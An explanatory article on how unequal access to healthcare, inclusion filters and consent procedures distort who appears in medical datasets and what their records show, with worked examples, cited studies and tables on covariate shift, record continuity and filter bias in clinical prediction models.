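# Unequal healthcare use as a source of covariate shift in medical data

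## How use of healthcare determines what a medical dataset contains

Hospitals, insurers and research groups hold large collections of patient data. Developers use them to build clinical prediction models, which estimate a person's risk of some event from facts such as age, blood pressure and past diagnoses. Many of these collections are observational medical data, which staff recorded during ordinary care or volunteers supplied on enrolling, with no study schedule to determine whom to see or what to measure. In a clinical trial, by contrast, researchers see participants on set dates and run the same tests on each. *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for drug companies that want to use such data as evidence, states that a record arises only when a patient interacts with the healthcare system. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Healthcare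 utilization is a collider* that someone who has used no healthcare has no chart, so no study of charts can include that person.

How much care people use depends partly on how ill they are and partly on their access to care, meaning whether they can get it when needed, given cost, insurance, distance, time and trust. Levesque, Harris and Russell (2013), in *Patient-centred access to health care*, define access as an opportunity and healthcare utilisation as that opportunity realised. A medical dataset records only utilisation, the care people actually use. Someone with two visits in five years may be healthy, or may be ill and unable to afford a third visit, and the dataset's entries can look the same in both cases. If one group has worse access than another, the dataset will tend to include fewer of its members and less information about each of them. A model built on that dataset may still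 be used to guide everyone's care.

### Four kinds of data

An electronic health record (EHR) is the record one health system keeps of the care it gives. It can be very detailed, with laboratory results and doctors' notes as well as diagnoses, but it usually omits care that a patient gets elsewhere. The contents of an EHR dataset also depend on which patients use the health system, a group that Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021) call the catchment in *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*. They imagine two EHR studies in the same area, one at a federally qualified health center (a type of community clinic in the US) and one at a large academic health system. The two studies would probably include quite different patients and could produce different estimates of how common a disease is locally. The academic system might also see its patients mainly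 for specialist care and have little of the information that their family doctors have.

Claims data are an insurer's record of the bills it receives for a person's care. They cover care from different providers and show whether a pharmacy filled a prescription, but only while the person is enrolled. Americans often change plans when they change jobs, as the FDA guidance notes, and each change can interrupt the record. People without insurance generate no claims, and a visit that a patient pays for privately may generate none either. Because claims are filed to obtain payment, they can describe a disease poorly even when they list every visit for it.

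The FDA's *Real-World Data* (2023), a companion guidance on registries, defines a registry as a system that enrols people who share a disease, a condition or exposure to a drug, and collects the same information about each in a standard format. A registry can therefore hold information that EHRs and claims often lack, such as how severe the disease is or whether patients take their medicines. But people who enrol may be sicker or less sick than other patients with the same disease, and may differ in income, self-care or support. A registry may also hold little about a patient's other conditions.

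A volunteer biobank, such as UK Biobank, stores biological samples and health data from people who agreed to take part. It can include people who do not go to hospital, but its volunteers select themselves. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) lists self-selection, non-response and dropout among the reasons a cohort may capture only a narrow range of patients. Some biobanks recruit from the patients of a single health system, so their participants are selected twice, first by using that system and then by agreeing to give a sample.

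### From illness to a row of data

Researchers usually turn these sources into a table with one row per patient. Ruth and Dana are two invented patients. Both are 61 and have early heart failure, meaning the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. Ruth has a salaried job, full insurance and a family doctor nearby. Dana cleans offices for hourly pay, has insurance only in some years, and lives two bus rides from the nearest clinic.

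Both women become breathless on the stairs. Ruth learned at a check-up what breathlessness can mean, but Dana puts it down to age. Levesque and colleagues call recognising such a problem the ability to perceive a need for care, and it depends on health knowledge, beliefs and how well services are publicised. The next step is deciding to seek care. Dana waits because her last doctor was dismissive. Once she decides to go, she has to reach a clinic and pay for the visit and the bus fare, and she loses a shift's wages. Levesque and colleagues give casual workers who cannot leave work to see a doctor as an example of restricted access. Ruth sees her doctor within a week. Dana goes to an emergency department eight months later, on a night when she cannot breathe lying down.

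Then somebody has to test for the disease. Ruth's doctor orders an ultrasound of the heart, and the result goes into her record. The FDA guidance gives four reasons why a test result may be absent from a dataset, and Dana could meet any of them:

- The emergency doctor treats the breathlessness and orders no ultrasound.
- The doctor orders one, and Dana cannot take another day off to have it.
- She has it at a different hospital, whose results never reach this dataset.
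- The result is on file as a scanned page, and the researchers' software cannot read it.

A finding becomes easy to count when someone enters a diagnosis code for it. US providers bill with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Ruth's cardiologist enters the code for heart failure, while Dana's emergency doctor, who has less information, enters the code for "shortness of breath". Similarly, Weiskopf and colleagues note that patients with gout are more likely to have the diagnosis properly documented if they see a specialist in joint disease. Even a correct code can mislead about when a patient was diagnosed, because a doctor may have first entered it when noting an old diagnosis.

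The hospital then releases records for research, except those of patients who refused, and the researchers apply their inclusion rules. "Patients with heart failure" is a conceptual definition, in the terms of the FDA guidance. Software needs an operational one, such as two heart-failure codes on different days and at least three visits in two years. Ruth meets this rule easily, but Dana, who has one visit and no heart-failure code, fails both parts. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein describe minimum-visit rules as common in EHR studies and warn that they can exclude many patients of particular kinds.

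If the researchers were instead building a model for everyone who comes to the emergency department, and accepted any patient with at least one visit, the dataset would include a row for Dana.

| Item | True state of both women | Ruth's row | Dana's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Present | 1 | 0 |
| Heart ultrasound | Abnormal | Abnormal | Blank |
| Blood pressure | High for years | Nine readings, mostly high | One reading, from the emergency visit |

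### Selection and recording

The strict rule excluded Dana from the dataset, which is an example of selection, the process that determines who appears. The loose rule included her, but with a record that makes her look healthier than she is. This is an example of recording, which determines what the dataset contains about the people in it. Unequal access affects both selection and recording, and they need different checks. Comparing the dataset with a census might show that it includes too few people like Dana, but it would not show that their records are wrong.

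The covariates, X, are the facts a model takes as inputs, and the outcome, Y, is what it predicts, such as admission to hospital within a year. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a trait, such as being uninsured. The target population is everyone on whom clinicians will use the model, whether or not they are in the data. A patient's recorded covariates, which are the values in the dataset, can differ from the true covariates, which are the patient's actual characteristics. For example, Dana's true value for heart failure is 1, but her recorded value is 0. X stands for the recorded covariates because the model uses only those.

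### Covariate shift and concept shift

P(X) is the distribution of the covariates X, or roughly how common each kind of patient is. P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, is how often the outcome Y occurs among patients with the same covariates. Two populations, such as a dataset and its target population or two subgroups within one hospital, can differ in either.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) differs between the populations, while P(Y | X) is equal.
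- **Concept shift:** P(Y | X) differs between the populations.

A dataset has covariate shift if it includes too few 80-year-olds, but those it includes have the same risk as other 80-year-olds with the same covariates. In concept shift, the diagnosis that goes with the same image changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

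Definitions of covariate shift and concept shift vary. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* uses "covariate shift" for any difference in P(X), whether or not P(Y | X) stays equal, partly because an unmeasured factor can easily change both. The narrower definition, which requires P(Y | X) to stay equal, is more useful for medical records because it separates a change in the mix of patients from a change in what a given record implies about a patient. The narrow definition of concept shift requires P(X) to stay equal. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, but they also say that several parts of the distribution usually shift together in healthcare. A definition that ruled out any change in P(X) would therefore exclude most real cases.

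It would be convenient if selection always produced covariate shift and nothing worse. Dockès and colleagues give the condition under which it does. Write S = 1 for a person who gets into the dataset. By Bayes' rule, the outcome rate that an analyst finds there is

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X).

If selection depends only on X, the two probabilities of selection are equal, the fraction is 1, and the rate in the dataset is correct. If selection also depends on the outcome among people with the same X, the rate is wrong. Suppose 100 people in the target population have identical covariates and 10 will have the outcome. A dataset that captures half of them regardless of outcome holds 50 people, 5 with the outcome, so the rate is still 10%. A dataset that captures all 10 people with the outcome and half of the other 90 holds 55 people, so the rate is about 18%. This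 can happen when an unrecorded factor affects both selection and outcome. In work on severe COVID-19, *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* suggests frailty and living in a care home as such factors.

Unequal recording can cause similar problems even without selection, because it can turn what would have been a covariate shift into a concept shift.

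### Missing values, and gaps that do not look missing

An analyst can at least see that Dana's ultrasound field is blank. How to handle the blank depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that Donald Rubin formalised in 1976. Let M = 1 when a value is missing.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(M | observed values, missing values) = P(M). The gap has nothing to do with the patient. A backlog in the laboratory could cause it.
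- **Missing at random:** P(M | observed values, missing values) = P(M | observed values). The chance of a gap varies between patients, but values that the dataset does hold account for the variation.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a gap still depends on the missing value itself, even among patients whose observed values are the same.

Gianfrancesco and Goldstein use body mass index to illustrate values missing at random and values missing not at random. If staff measure it less often in men than in women, and the dataset records sex, the values are missing at random, and an analyst can estimate them from those of other men. If staff measure it less often in underweight people, the values are missing not at random, because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Poor access to care can easily lead to this second, harder case. Suppose that patients who cannot afford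 visits have higher blood pressure and fewer readings, and that the dataset does not include who could not afford visits. The recorded readings then come disproportionately from people with lower blood pressure. An analyst cannot tell which case applies from the dataset alone, because that would require the missing values.

Dana's heart-failure entry is a harder problem because it isn't blank. An EHR stores diagnoses as a list of codes that somebody entered. To build a table, software looks for the heart-failure code and writes 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't. A 0 can mean that the patient does not have heart failure, but it can also mean that nobody tested for it, that another hospital made the diagnosis, or that a doctor mentioned it only in a typed note. The table doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a standard count of missing values will show the column as complete. Gianfrancesco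 and Goldstein note that diagnosis codes tend to have high specificity (few people without the disease have the code) and low sensitivity (many people with the disease lack it). The absence of a code is therefore much weaker evidence of health than its presence is of disease.

Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, describe a hypothetical model that ranks emergency patients for beds, partly on past diagnoses such as heart failure. The model cannot distinguish a patient with a full record and no history of heart failure from one whose heart failure was recorded only in another hospital's system. It scores both as lower risk, so the second patient may wait for a bed they would have been given if the model had used their full history.

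### Which differences harm a model, and for whom

Groups of patients in a medical dataset nearly always differ in some way, and many of those differences do no harm. Under pure covariate shift, a flexible model with enough data can still be right for an under-represented group, because the relationship it learned also holds for them. But a model that is too rigid may fit well only where the data are dense, as Dockès and colleagues explain. *Covariate shift*, a tutorial that builds on their paper, constructs an example from intensive-care records. The risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, mostly falls as the delay before intensive care gets shorter, but it jumps for patients who go there immediately. A linear model trained mainly on late arrivals follows the downward trend and misses the jump, so it predicts the lowest risk for some of the patients in most danger.

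Concept shift is worse because more data from the same source will not remove it. Suppose a 0 for heart failure nearly always means a healthy heart among patients with good access to care, but often means undiagnosed heart failure among patients with poor access. A model given only the 0 must produce the same estimate for both groups. If most of its training rows came from patients with good access, the estimate will be about right for them and too low for patients with poor access. When the group with poor access is small, the error may barely affect accuracy averaged over all patients. It is therefore useful for someone building or auditing a model to ask which differences in selection and recording make its predictions wrong, and for which subgroup.

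## Finding the patients left out by unequal access and by inclusion rules

An analyst can find out who is missing from a dataset by comparing each group's share of it with that group's share of a second source that counts the target population. The right source depends on what the model is for. A model that ranks emergency patients for beds only scores people who reach the emergency department, so the department's log of arrivals is enough. For a model that picks out adults for heart screening, the source must also include people who have no doctor.

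A census counts residents whether or not they use care, which makes it the natural reference for a hospital's catchment. Catchments have no official border, so the analyst has to draw one, perhaps around the postcodes where most of the patients live. An insurer's roll includes members who made no claims all year, so it gives a direct count of insured people who used no care, but it omits the uninsured. Household surveys cover insurance and skipped care, but few are large enough to describe one county. The estimates behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *Uninsured Rates Down in 65 Counties, Up in 427 Counties* (2026) give insurance coverage for people under 65 in each of 3,143 counties. They break it down by age group, sex and income, though by race and Hispanic origin only for whole states.

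Any reference should cover the same ages, places and dates as the dataset. Otherwise the analyst may mistake a difference in age for a difference in access.

### A comparison with the census in Minnesota

In *Population Estimates and Hypertension and Diabetes Prevalence*, Winkelman, Bergmann and colleagues (2026) compared patients with residents across Minnesota. They pooled the EHRs of the state's 11 largest health systems, removed duplicates, and counted everyone with a Minnesota address and a visit between 2018 and 2020. The total was 92.4% of the 2020 census count, but coverage varied a lot between groups.

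| Group | Patients per 100 residents in the census, all ages | Ages 0–17 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 68 | 57 |
| Hispanic | 74 | 64 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 87 | 89 |
| White | 90 | 82 |
| Black | 117 | 110 |

A ratio of 117 can't be a true coverage rate. Winkelman and colleagues suggest that the census undercounted Black residents, which would make the real coverage lower than 117 by an unknown amount. They also suggest that American Indian patients may use Indian Health Service clinics, which are outside the 11 systems, so their medical records would exist but not in this dataset. A single hospital's dataset would presumably have larger gaps than one pooled from 11 systems.

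Differences in labelling are another problem. Among Minnesotans over 65, the EHRs recorded four times as many people of "other" race as the census did, and it's hard to see how unequal access could explain that. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* compared EHR labels with Census Bureau labels for 5.86 million patients and found that the two can disagree and the EHR label is sometimes missing. Analysts should therefore keep "unknown" as a separate group and be wary of small differences between the other groups.

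Including enough people also doesn't guarantee good records. In the Minnesota EHRs, neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents had less recorded hypertension, after adjustment for age, poverty and other factors. Federal estimates based on a telephone survey showed the opposite pattern. Winkelman and colleagues list unequal access, missed diagnoses and faulty assumptions in the federal estimates as possible reasons for the difference.

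### Cost, insurance and people who could never appear

Some people have a low chance of entering a dataset, and others have none. Weighting, a later step, can count an included person more heavily but cannot add a kind of person who is absent. For any dataset, it therefore helps to identify who could never have been included, such as people without insurance in claims data or people who don't use the health system that keeps an EHR.

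*Key Facts about the Uninsured Population* (Tolbert, Cervantes, et al., 2026) reports that in 2024, 46.2% of uninsured adults under 65 had not seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous 12 months. A dataset built from one year of visits would omit nearly half of this group. Cost led 38.6% of uninsured adults to delay or go without care or medication, compared with 17.0% of adults with private insurance and 18.8% of those with public insurance. Because far more adults are insured than uninsured, these rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the adults who delayed or went without care because of cost had insurance, so an audit that checks only insurance status would miss most of them.

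PBS News' *About 1 in 3 Americans skipped medical care in recent months* (2026) reported on a Gallup poll about cost as a barrier to care. Such polls show how common the barrier is, but they don't measure how many people are missing from a dataset, because someone who skipped one appointment may still appear in the data through others they kept.

These barriers fall unevenly. KFF's *Americans’ Challenges with Health Care Costs* (2026) found that uninsured, Black, Hispanic and lower-income adults were disproportionately likely to struggle with the cost of care. Cohen and Briones (2026), in *Health Insurance Coverage*, a release of federal survey results for 2025, give the share of adults aged 18 to 64 without insurance:

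- **By race and ethnicity:** 21.9% of Hispanic adults, 11.3% of Black adults, 8.5% of White adults and 4.9% of Asian adults.
- **By income:** around 20% of adults below twice the federal poverty line, and 4.4% of those above four times the line.
- **By state:** 18.1% in states that have not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 9.0% in states that have.

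So a claims dataset from a state without the expansion starts with about twice as large a gap as a dataset from a state with it.

US coverage has also been changing. Extra federal subsidies for marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves, have expired, and Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that about 5 million fewer people would enrol in those plans in 2026 than in 2025. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026), the December release of the same federal survey, found that the share of people under 65 with a marketplace plan fell from 6.3% in 2025 to 5.4% in February–June 2026. The uninsured share of adults aged 18 to 64 went from 11.6% to 12.6%, a change within the survey's margin of error. *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts* (Steinzor, 2026) reports a clearer rise, from 8.9% in 2024 to 11.2% in 2026, in a separate survey by the Commonwealth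 Fund, a health research foundation. Another 12% of working-age adults in that survey had gone without insurance for part of the year.

Coverage is due to change more from January 2027, when a law passed in 2025 starts to impose work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks on adults covered by the Medicaid expansion. Tolbert and colleagues cite a Congressional Budget Office projection that this law and the lapsed subsidies will together leave over 14 million more people uninsured in 2034. People who lose insurance drop out of claims data at once, and their EHRs probably gain fewer entries as they cut back on visits, even though their illnesses continue. A developer who trained a model on records from 2022 to 2024 should therefore compare them with a reference from the year in which clinicians will use the model, and repeat the comparison as coverage changes.

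### Measuring care given outside the system

An EHR usually omits care given elsewhere, so its diagnoses can easily be wrong. Ramey, Takasuka and Capra (2025), in *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions*, describe a study in which software misclassified the type 2 diabetes status of as many as 33% of patients who had used more than one medical centre. They add that minority patients tend to have more fragmented records.

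Data continuity is the share of a patient's care that the record system being studied captures. Measuring it requires a second record of the same person's care, usually claims. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, linked EHRs from a Florida research network to Medicaid claims. They included adults with at least 12 months of both kinds of data and scored each patient's continuity over one year:

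The score is the average of two ratios: outpatient encounters in the EHR to outpatient encounters in claims, and inpatient encounters in the EHR to inpatient encounters in claims.

An older version of the score was undefined for patients with no admissions because it divided by zero. Lee and colleagues use the outpatient share alone for those patients, and the inpatient share alone for patients who had only admissions.

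Suppose Dana has insurance for a year and makes five outpatient visits, one of them at the hospital that supplies the dataset. Her score is 20%. If she is also admitted once, to a different hospital, her score is the average of 20% and 0%, or 10%. If she is instead admitted to the hospital that supplies the dataset, her score is 60%. A single admission counts as much as all her outpatient visits together, so the score can be quite unstable for someone who uses little care.

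The mean score in Florida was 20%, and 91.9% of patients scored below 50%. Lee and colleagues raised this mean by leaving out patients who scored zero, so it covers only people with some of their care on record. They cite similarly low means on the older score, 27% in Massachusetts and 26% in North Carolina. When they repeated their analysis on privately insured patients in Louisiana, 77.9% scored below 50%.

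They then checked how much the missing care distorts the data. For each patient they calculated the Charlson and Elixhauser indices, which summarise how ill someone is by adding up points for serious diseases. They calculated each index once from the EHR alone and once from the EHR and claims together. They also compared the recorded frequency of 30 chronic conditions and 12 common medicines, using the standardised difference, the gap between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation.

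| Gap between the EHR alone and the EHR with claims | Continuity below 10% | Continuity 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Charlson index, points | 2.24 | 0.34 |
| Elixhauser index, points | 3.14 | 0.11 |
| Chronic conditions, mean standardised difference | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Medicines, mean standardised difference | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Most of the improvement occurred by a score of about 30%. The standardised differences were below 0.10 by that point and stayed low at higher scores, so Lee and colleagues set 30% as the threshold for high continuity. Capturing less than a third of someone's encounters is enough because doctors tend to code a chronic disease at many visits, and only one of those codes needs to be captured.

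A dataset could be at the 0.10 benchmark and still lack many of the diagnoses that a prediction model needs. The benchmark comes from studies that compare treatments, where researchers use it to judge whether two groups of patients are similar enough. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease but the EHR lists it for only 3%. The standardised difference is then about 0.10, although the EHR has missed two in five cases. For a disease that affects 20% of patients, the same value corresponds to missing about one case in five.

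Continuity also differed between groups. In Lee and colleagues' counts for Florida, 884 of 3,495 White patients (25%) reached the 30% threshold, as did 682 of 2,461 Black patients (28%) and 376 of 2,190 Hispanic patients (17%). Lee and colleagues write that a higher proportion of White patients than Black patients had high continuity, which contradicts these counts. White patients made up the largest share of the high-continuity group (44%), but they were also the largest group overall.

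Lack of insurance can't explain the low Hispanic figure, since everyone in the Florida data had Medicaid claims. The pattern was different in the Louisiana data, where Hispanic patients were the group most likely to have high continuity and fewer than 20% of Black patients had it. An analyst therefore can't assume that the group with the least complete records in one dataset will also have the least complete records in another.

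### What inclusion rules remove

Researchers drop incomplete records with filters, which are inclusion rules such as a minimum number of visits or a blood pressure reading on file. They have good reason to, because the data are much worse for patients with low continuity. But the 30% threshold would keep only 24% of the Florida patients and would reduce the Hispanic share from 26% to 19%.

Filters also change how ill the remaining patients are, because sick people have more visits. Rasmussen-Torvik, Furmanchuk and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of number of healthcare visits on study sample selection*, tested this in three health systems in the American Midwest, using records from 2016. They raised the minimum number of visits in the year from two to six, keeping their definitions of three diseases fixed. Requiring six visits nearly halved the sample at every site. The number of patients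 with each disease fell much more slowly, so the diseases appeared more common. These are the figures for ages 46 to 65:

| Disease | Site | Prevalence with at least two visits | Prevalence with at least six visits | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 69% |
| Heart attack | 2 | 0.30% | 0.48% | 60% |
| Heart attack | 3 | 0.32% | 0.44% | 38% |
| Persistent asthma | 1 | 0.98% | 1.48% | 51% |
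| Persistent asthma | 2 | 1.97% | 2.94% | 49% |
| Persistent asthma | 3 | 2.34% | 3.35% | 43% |

Rasmussen-Torvik and colleagues give two reasons for the increase. Patients with more visits have more complete records, so their diseases are more likely to be on file, and a stricter rule also discards healthy people. The first would make the higher figure more accurate and the second less accurate, but we can't separate the two effects with these data. No standard correction exists either, because the increase varies by site and disease.

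Selection of this kind depends on the outcome, so it causes more than covariate shift. It is especially likely when the qualifying visits fall in the same period as the outcome. A heart attack leads to an admission and several follow-up appointments, which can be enough to bring the patient into the dataset. A developer can avoid this problem by counting only visits before the prediction date, although people who were already ill will still qualify more easily.

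Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, worked on a larger scale, applying every combination of 16 filters to the EHRs of 12 million patients at seven health systems. Only 35.0% of all patients had a diagnosis on file, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one medication, so a filter on medications also selects strongly for diagnoses. In an insurer's database of 7 million members, most filters selected people who were older and more often female, and could remove large numbers of members whose data were complete. For example, a healthy 30-year-old man who never sees a doctor has a record that is correctly empty.

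*Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 filters, one at a time, to four datasets with almost 12 million people in total. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, requiring a medication record kept 33% of patients, and requiring six years of observation kept 18%. Sixteen of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients there. At Columbia University's medical centre in New York, American Indian patients were the worst affected of the groups with a known race. With samples this large, however, even a small gap is statistically significant, so the number of significant results doesn't measure how much damage a filter does.

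Losses at both hospitals were heaviest among patients whose race was unknown, who made up 36% of the Cedars-Sinai dataset and 60% of Columbia's. Patients with little data in their records are probably less likely to have their race recorded. Comparisons between known groups therefore leave out many of the people the filters remove, and may well understate the differences.

Losses were more even in All of Us, a US research programme that deliberately recruits from under-represented groups. However, requiring just one week of observation removed 98% of participants, even though nearly all of them had an outpatient visit on file. This is probably an artefact of how the dataset stores observation periods, and it's a good reason to check what a filter measures before using it.

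Strict filters don't always remove disadvantaged patients at a higher rate. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* describes 454,612 patients, mostly young adults, at a New York health system. A rule requiring sufficient data removed 60% of them, but the share with Medicaid only rose from 22.2% to 23.2%. The rule may still have changed the mix of patients in ways that sex and insurance type don't capture, such as how healthy they were.

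*Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* argues that researchers should exclude patients whose records fall short of a minimum standard of completeness, though it accepts that this favours less healthy people. It recommends requiring that patients get their primary care from the organisation that holds the EHR. This rule is more sensible than requiring many visits, since a healthy person with a family doctor in the system can meet it, but it still excludes Dana, who has no family doctor.

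Filtering causes a further problem for prediction models that matters less in other research. Researchers comparing two drugs can choose whom to study, but a clinical model has to score whoever comes in. If developers train a model only on patients with nearly complete records, and clinicians then use it on everyone, including Dana, the filter itself creates a concept shift between training and use. If a filter is necessary, the cleanest solution is to apply the same rule in the clinic and give no score to patients who fail it, but those patients then get no benefit from the model.

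### Correcting a filter for fairness

Most hospitals have no linked claims, so they can't calculate the continuity score. Lee and colleagues built a model to predict from the EHR alone whether a patient would reach the 30% threshold, using inputs such as the number of outpatient visits and whether staff had recorded body mass index. Given one patient with high continuity and one with low, the best version ranked them correctly 77% of the time. The other accuracy figures they report imply that fewer than half of the patients it labelled as high-continuity met the threshold. They also acknowledge that the model can't reliably distinguish a patient who goes elsewhere from one who is healthy and rarely needs care.

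The miss rate is the share of patients with truly high continuity whom the model labels as low. A researcher who used the model as a filter would wrongly exclude these patients. The miss rate was 0.60 for Hispanic patients, 0.35 for White patients and 0.25 for Black patients.

Lee and colleagues used adversarial debiasing to narrow the gaps. In this method, a second model predicts each patient's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model whenever that prediction is correct. They ran the correction separately for each pair of groups.

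| Comparison | Group | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic and White | Hispanic | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Hispanic and White | White | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Black and White | Black | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Black and White | White | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The ratio between the groups' miss rates moved close to 1 in both comparisons, which counts as an improvement on the fairness measure. In one comparison, Hispanic patients gained, but White patients lost about as much. In the other, both groups did worse, and the miss rate doubled for Black patients, who had been the best served.

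If these rates held across all the Florida patients, a research cohort selected with the original model would include about 150 of the 376 Hispanic patients with high continuity and about 575 of the 884 White ones. The corrected model would include about 203 and 442. Hispanic patients would go from 21% to 31% of the correctly included patients in these two groups, and the total would fall by about 80. A perfect model would give 30%. But Hispanic patients were 39% of the two groups before anyone applied a threshold, and correcting the model's errors can't undo the drop from 39% to 30%, because the threshold itself causes it. Lee and colleagues likewise note that debiasing doesn't address the causes of fragmented records.

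With a smaller set of inputs, the same method lowered the miss rate for both groups, from 0.52 to 0.25 for Hispanic patients and from 0.35 to 0.33 for White patients. That version was somewhat less accurate overall before correction, and Lee and colleagues warn that reducing misses can let in more patients with incomplete records. Anyone choosing between such models should check each group's miss rate and false inclusions, because the ratio alone can improve while every group does worse.

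### Reporting group sizes before and after every filter

Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the size of each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering. This takes little work and can be done for any grouping, including insurance and income. Ideally, the counts start with the target population, because otherwise they omit people who never entered the dataset.

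*Using a population health management approach to enroll participants* includes a table of this kind for a diabetes-prevention trial in Omaha, Nebraska. Hispanic people were 14% of the city's population but only 4% of the eligible patients that recruiters found in a local EHR, and 3% of those who enrolled. Nearly all of this drop occurred before recruiters sent any invitations. African Americans were 12% of the city's population, 11% of the eligible patients and 12% of those screened by telephone, but only 7% of those screened in person. Better recruitment might have helped with the loss of African Americans, but not much with the loss of Hispanic people. The eligible patients were also older than the city's population, with a mean age of 49 against 35, so some of the Hispanic gap may be due to age.

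Here is a made-up example for a hospital whose catchment has 100,000 adults. Each cell gives the number of people and their share of the row.

| Stage | Private insurance | Public insurance | Uninsured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the catchment | 65,000 (65%) | 22,000 (22%) | 13,000 (13%) | 100,000 |
| At least one visit in two years | 40,000 (68%) | 15,000 (25%) | 4,000 (7%) | 59,000 |
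| At least three visits | 25,000 (67%) | 11,000 (30%) | 1,200 (3%) | 37,200 |
| Blood pressure and cholesterol on file | 20,000 (68%) | 8,800 (30%) | 800 (3%) | 29,600 |

The share of uninsured adults falls from 13% to 3%. Dividing each count by the one above it shows which steps cause the drop. The first step keeps 31% of uninsured adults and 62% of privately insured ones. The three-visit rule keeps 30% and 63% of those remaining, and the last filter keeps 67% and 80%. The developers can't undo the first loss by changing their rules, because the 9,000 uninsured adults removed at that step have no recent visits to include. But they can relax the three-visit rule, which removes another 2,800.

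They should also rerun the table and the model with minimums of one, two and three visits, since Rasmussen-Torvik and colleagues advise reporting results for a range of sample definitions. If the model's predictions for uninsured patients change a lot with the minimum, the choice of rule is affecting those patients' care, and the developers need to justify it. A real table should also have a column for patients whose insurance status is unknown.

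## Measuring the effect of consent and opt-out

A patient with a full medical record can still be missing from a research dataset because they refused the use of their data or never gave permission. Consent bias is the difference between results from people whose data may be used and results from everyone. Its size depends a lot on how researchers ask for consent.

- **Opt-in:** researchers may use a person's data only if that person actively agrees. The dataset loses people who object, but also people who never opened the letter or meant to reply later.
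- **Opt-out:** researchers may use the data unless the person objects. The dataset loses only people who knew they had a choice and took the trouble to refuse.
- **Volunteer enrolment:** people join a study, which can mean travelling to a centre, answering questions and giving samples. This takes the most effort, so it tends to select people most strongly.

Some of the things that limit access to care also make people less likely to return a form. For example, someone who works hourly shifts and had a bad experience with their last doctor might well not answer a letter about the use of their medical data. They would then be left out of the dataset under opt-in but included under opt-out.

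### Studies of opt-in and opt-out

*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which researchers asked real people for permission to use their records. Thirteen used opt-in, one used opt-out and one compared the two. In the 13 opt-in studies, 84% of about 72,400 people agreed. In the opt-out study, from Minnesota, 96.8% of 2,463 people did not opt out.

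That gap looks modest partly because three large studies account for over four-fifths of the people in the 84% figure. These studies asked for consent in conversation or at hospital registration, when agreeing takes little effort. The pooled consent rate in the other ten studies is about 66%, and the opt-in studies that asked by post averaged 56.5%.

The one direct comparison found a far larger gap. Berry and colleagues wrote to 1,129 mothers in South Australia about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records, and randomly assigned each mother to opt-in or opt-out. Only 21% of the opt-in group agreed, while 95.6% of the opt-out group stayed in. The other 444 mothers in the opt-in group did not reply. Most of them probably had no strong objection, since only 4.4% of the similar opt-out group objected, though some mothers in the opt-out group may have stayed in only because they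 never read the letter.

De Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in are more likely to be male, better educated, richer and healthier. Each of these differences rests on one or two studies:

- **Education:** both studies that tested it found that people who agreed had more education. In Berry's opt-in group, mothers with a degree were over three times as likely to agree as mothers who left school at about 16.
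- **Income and deprivation:** one of two studies found higher income among people who agreed, and one of two found more refusal in deprived areas.
- **Sex:** one of four studies found that women were less likely to agree.
- **Health:** two of four studies found worse health among people who did not agree. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry that Elwood and colleagues studied, 13% of the patients without consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those with consent. Some of the first group may never have received the form.
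- **Age:** the results went in both directions.

There is much less evidence on opt-out. The review, whose search ended in August 2021, found only two studies, published in 1999 and 2012. Neither found a significant difference in any characteristic it tested other than age or sex, but Berry's opt-out group had only 25 refusals and the Minnesota study about 79. With so few, even a large difference could easily go undetected. Neither study reported on ethnicity. De Man and colleagues suggest that opt-out samples are more representative, which is plausible, but mainly because few people opt out. We can't tell from these studies whether the people who opt out resemble those who stay.

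### Volunteers for UK Biobank and All of Us

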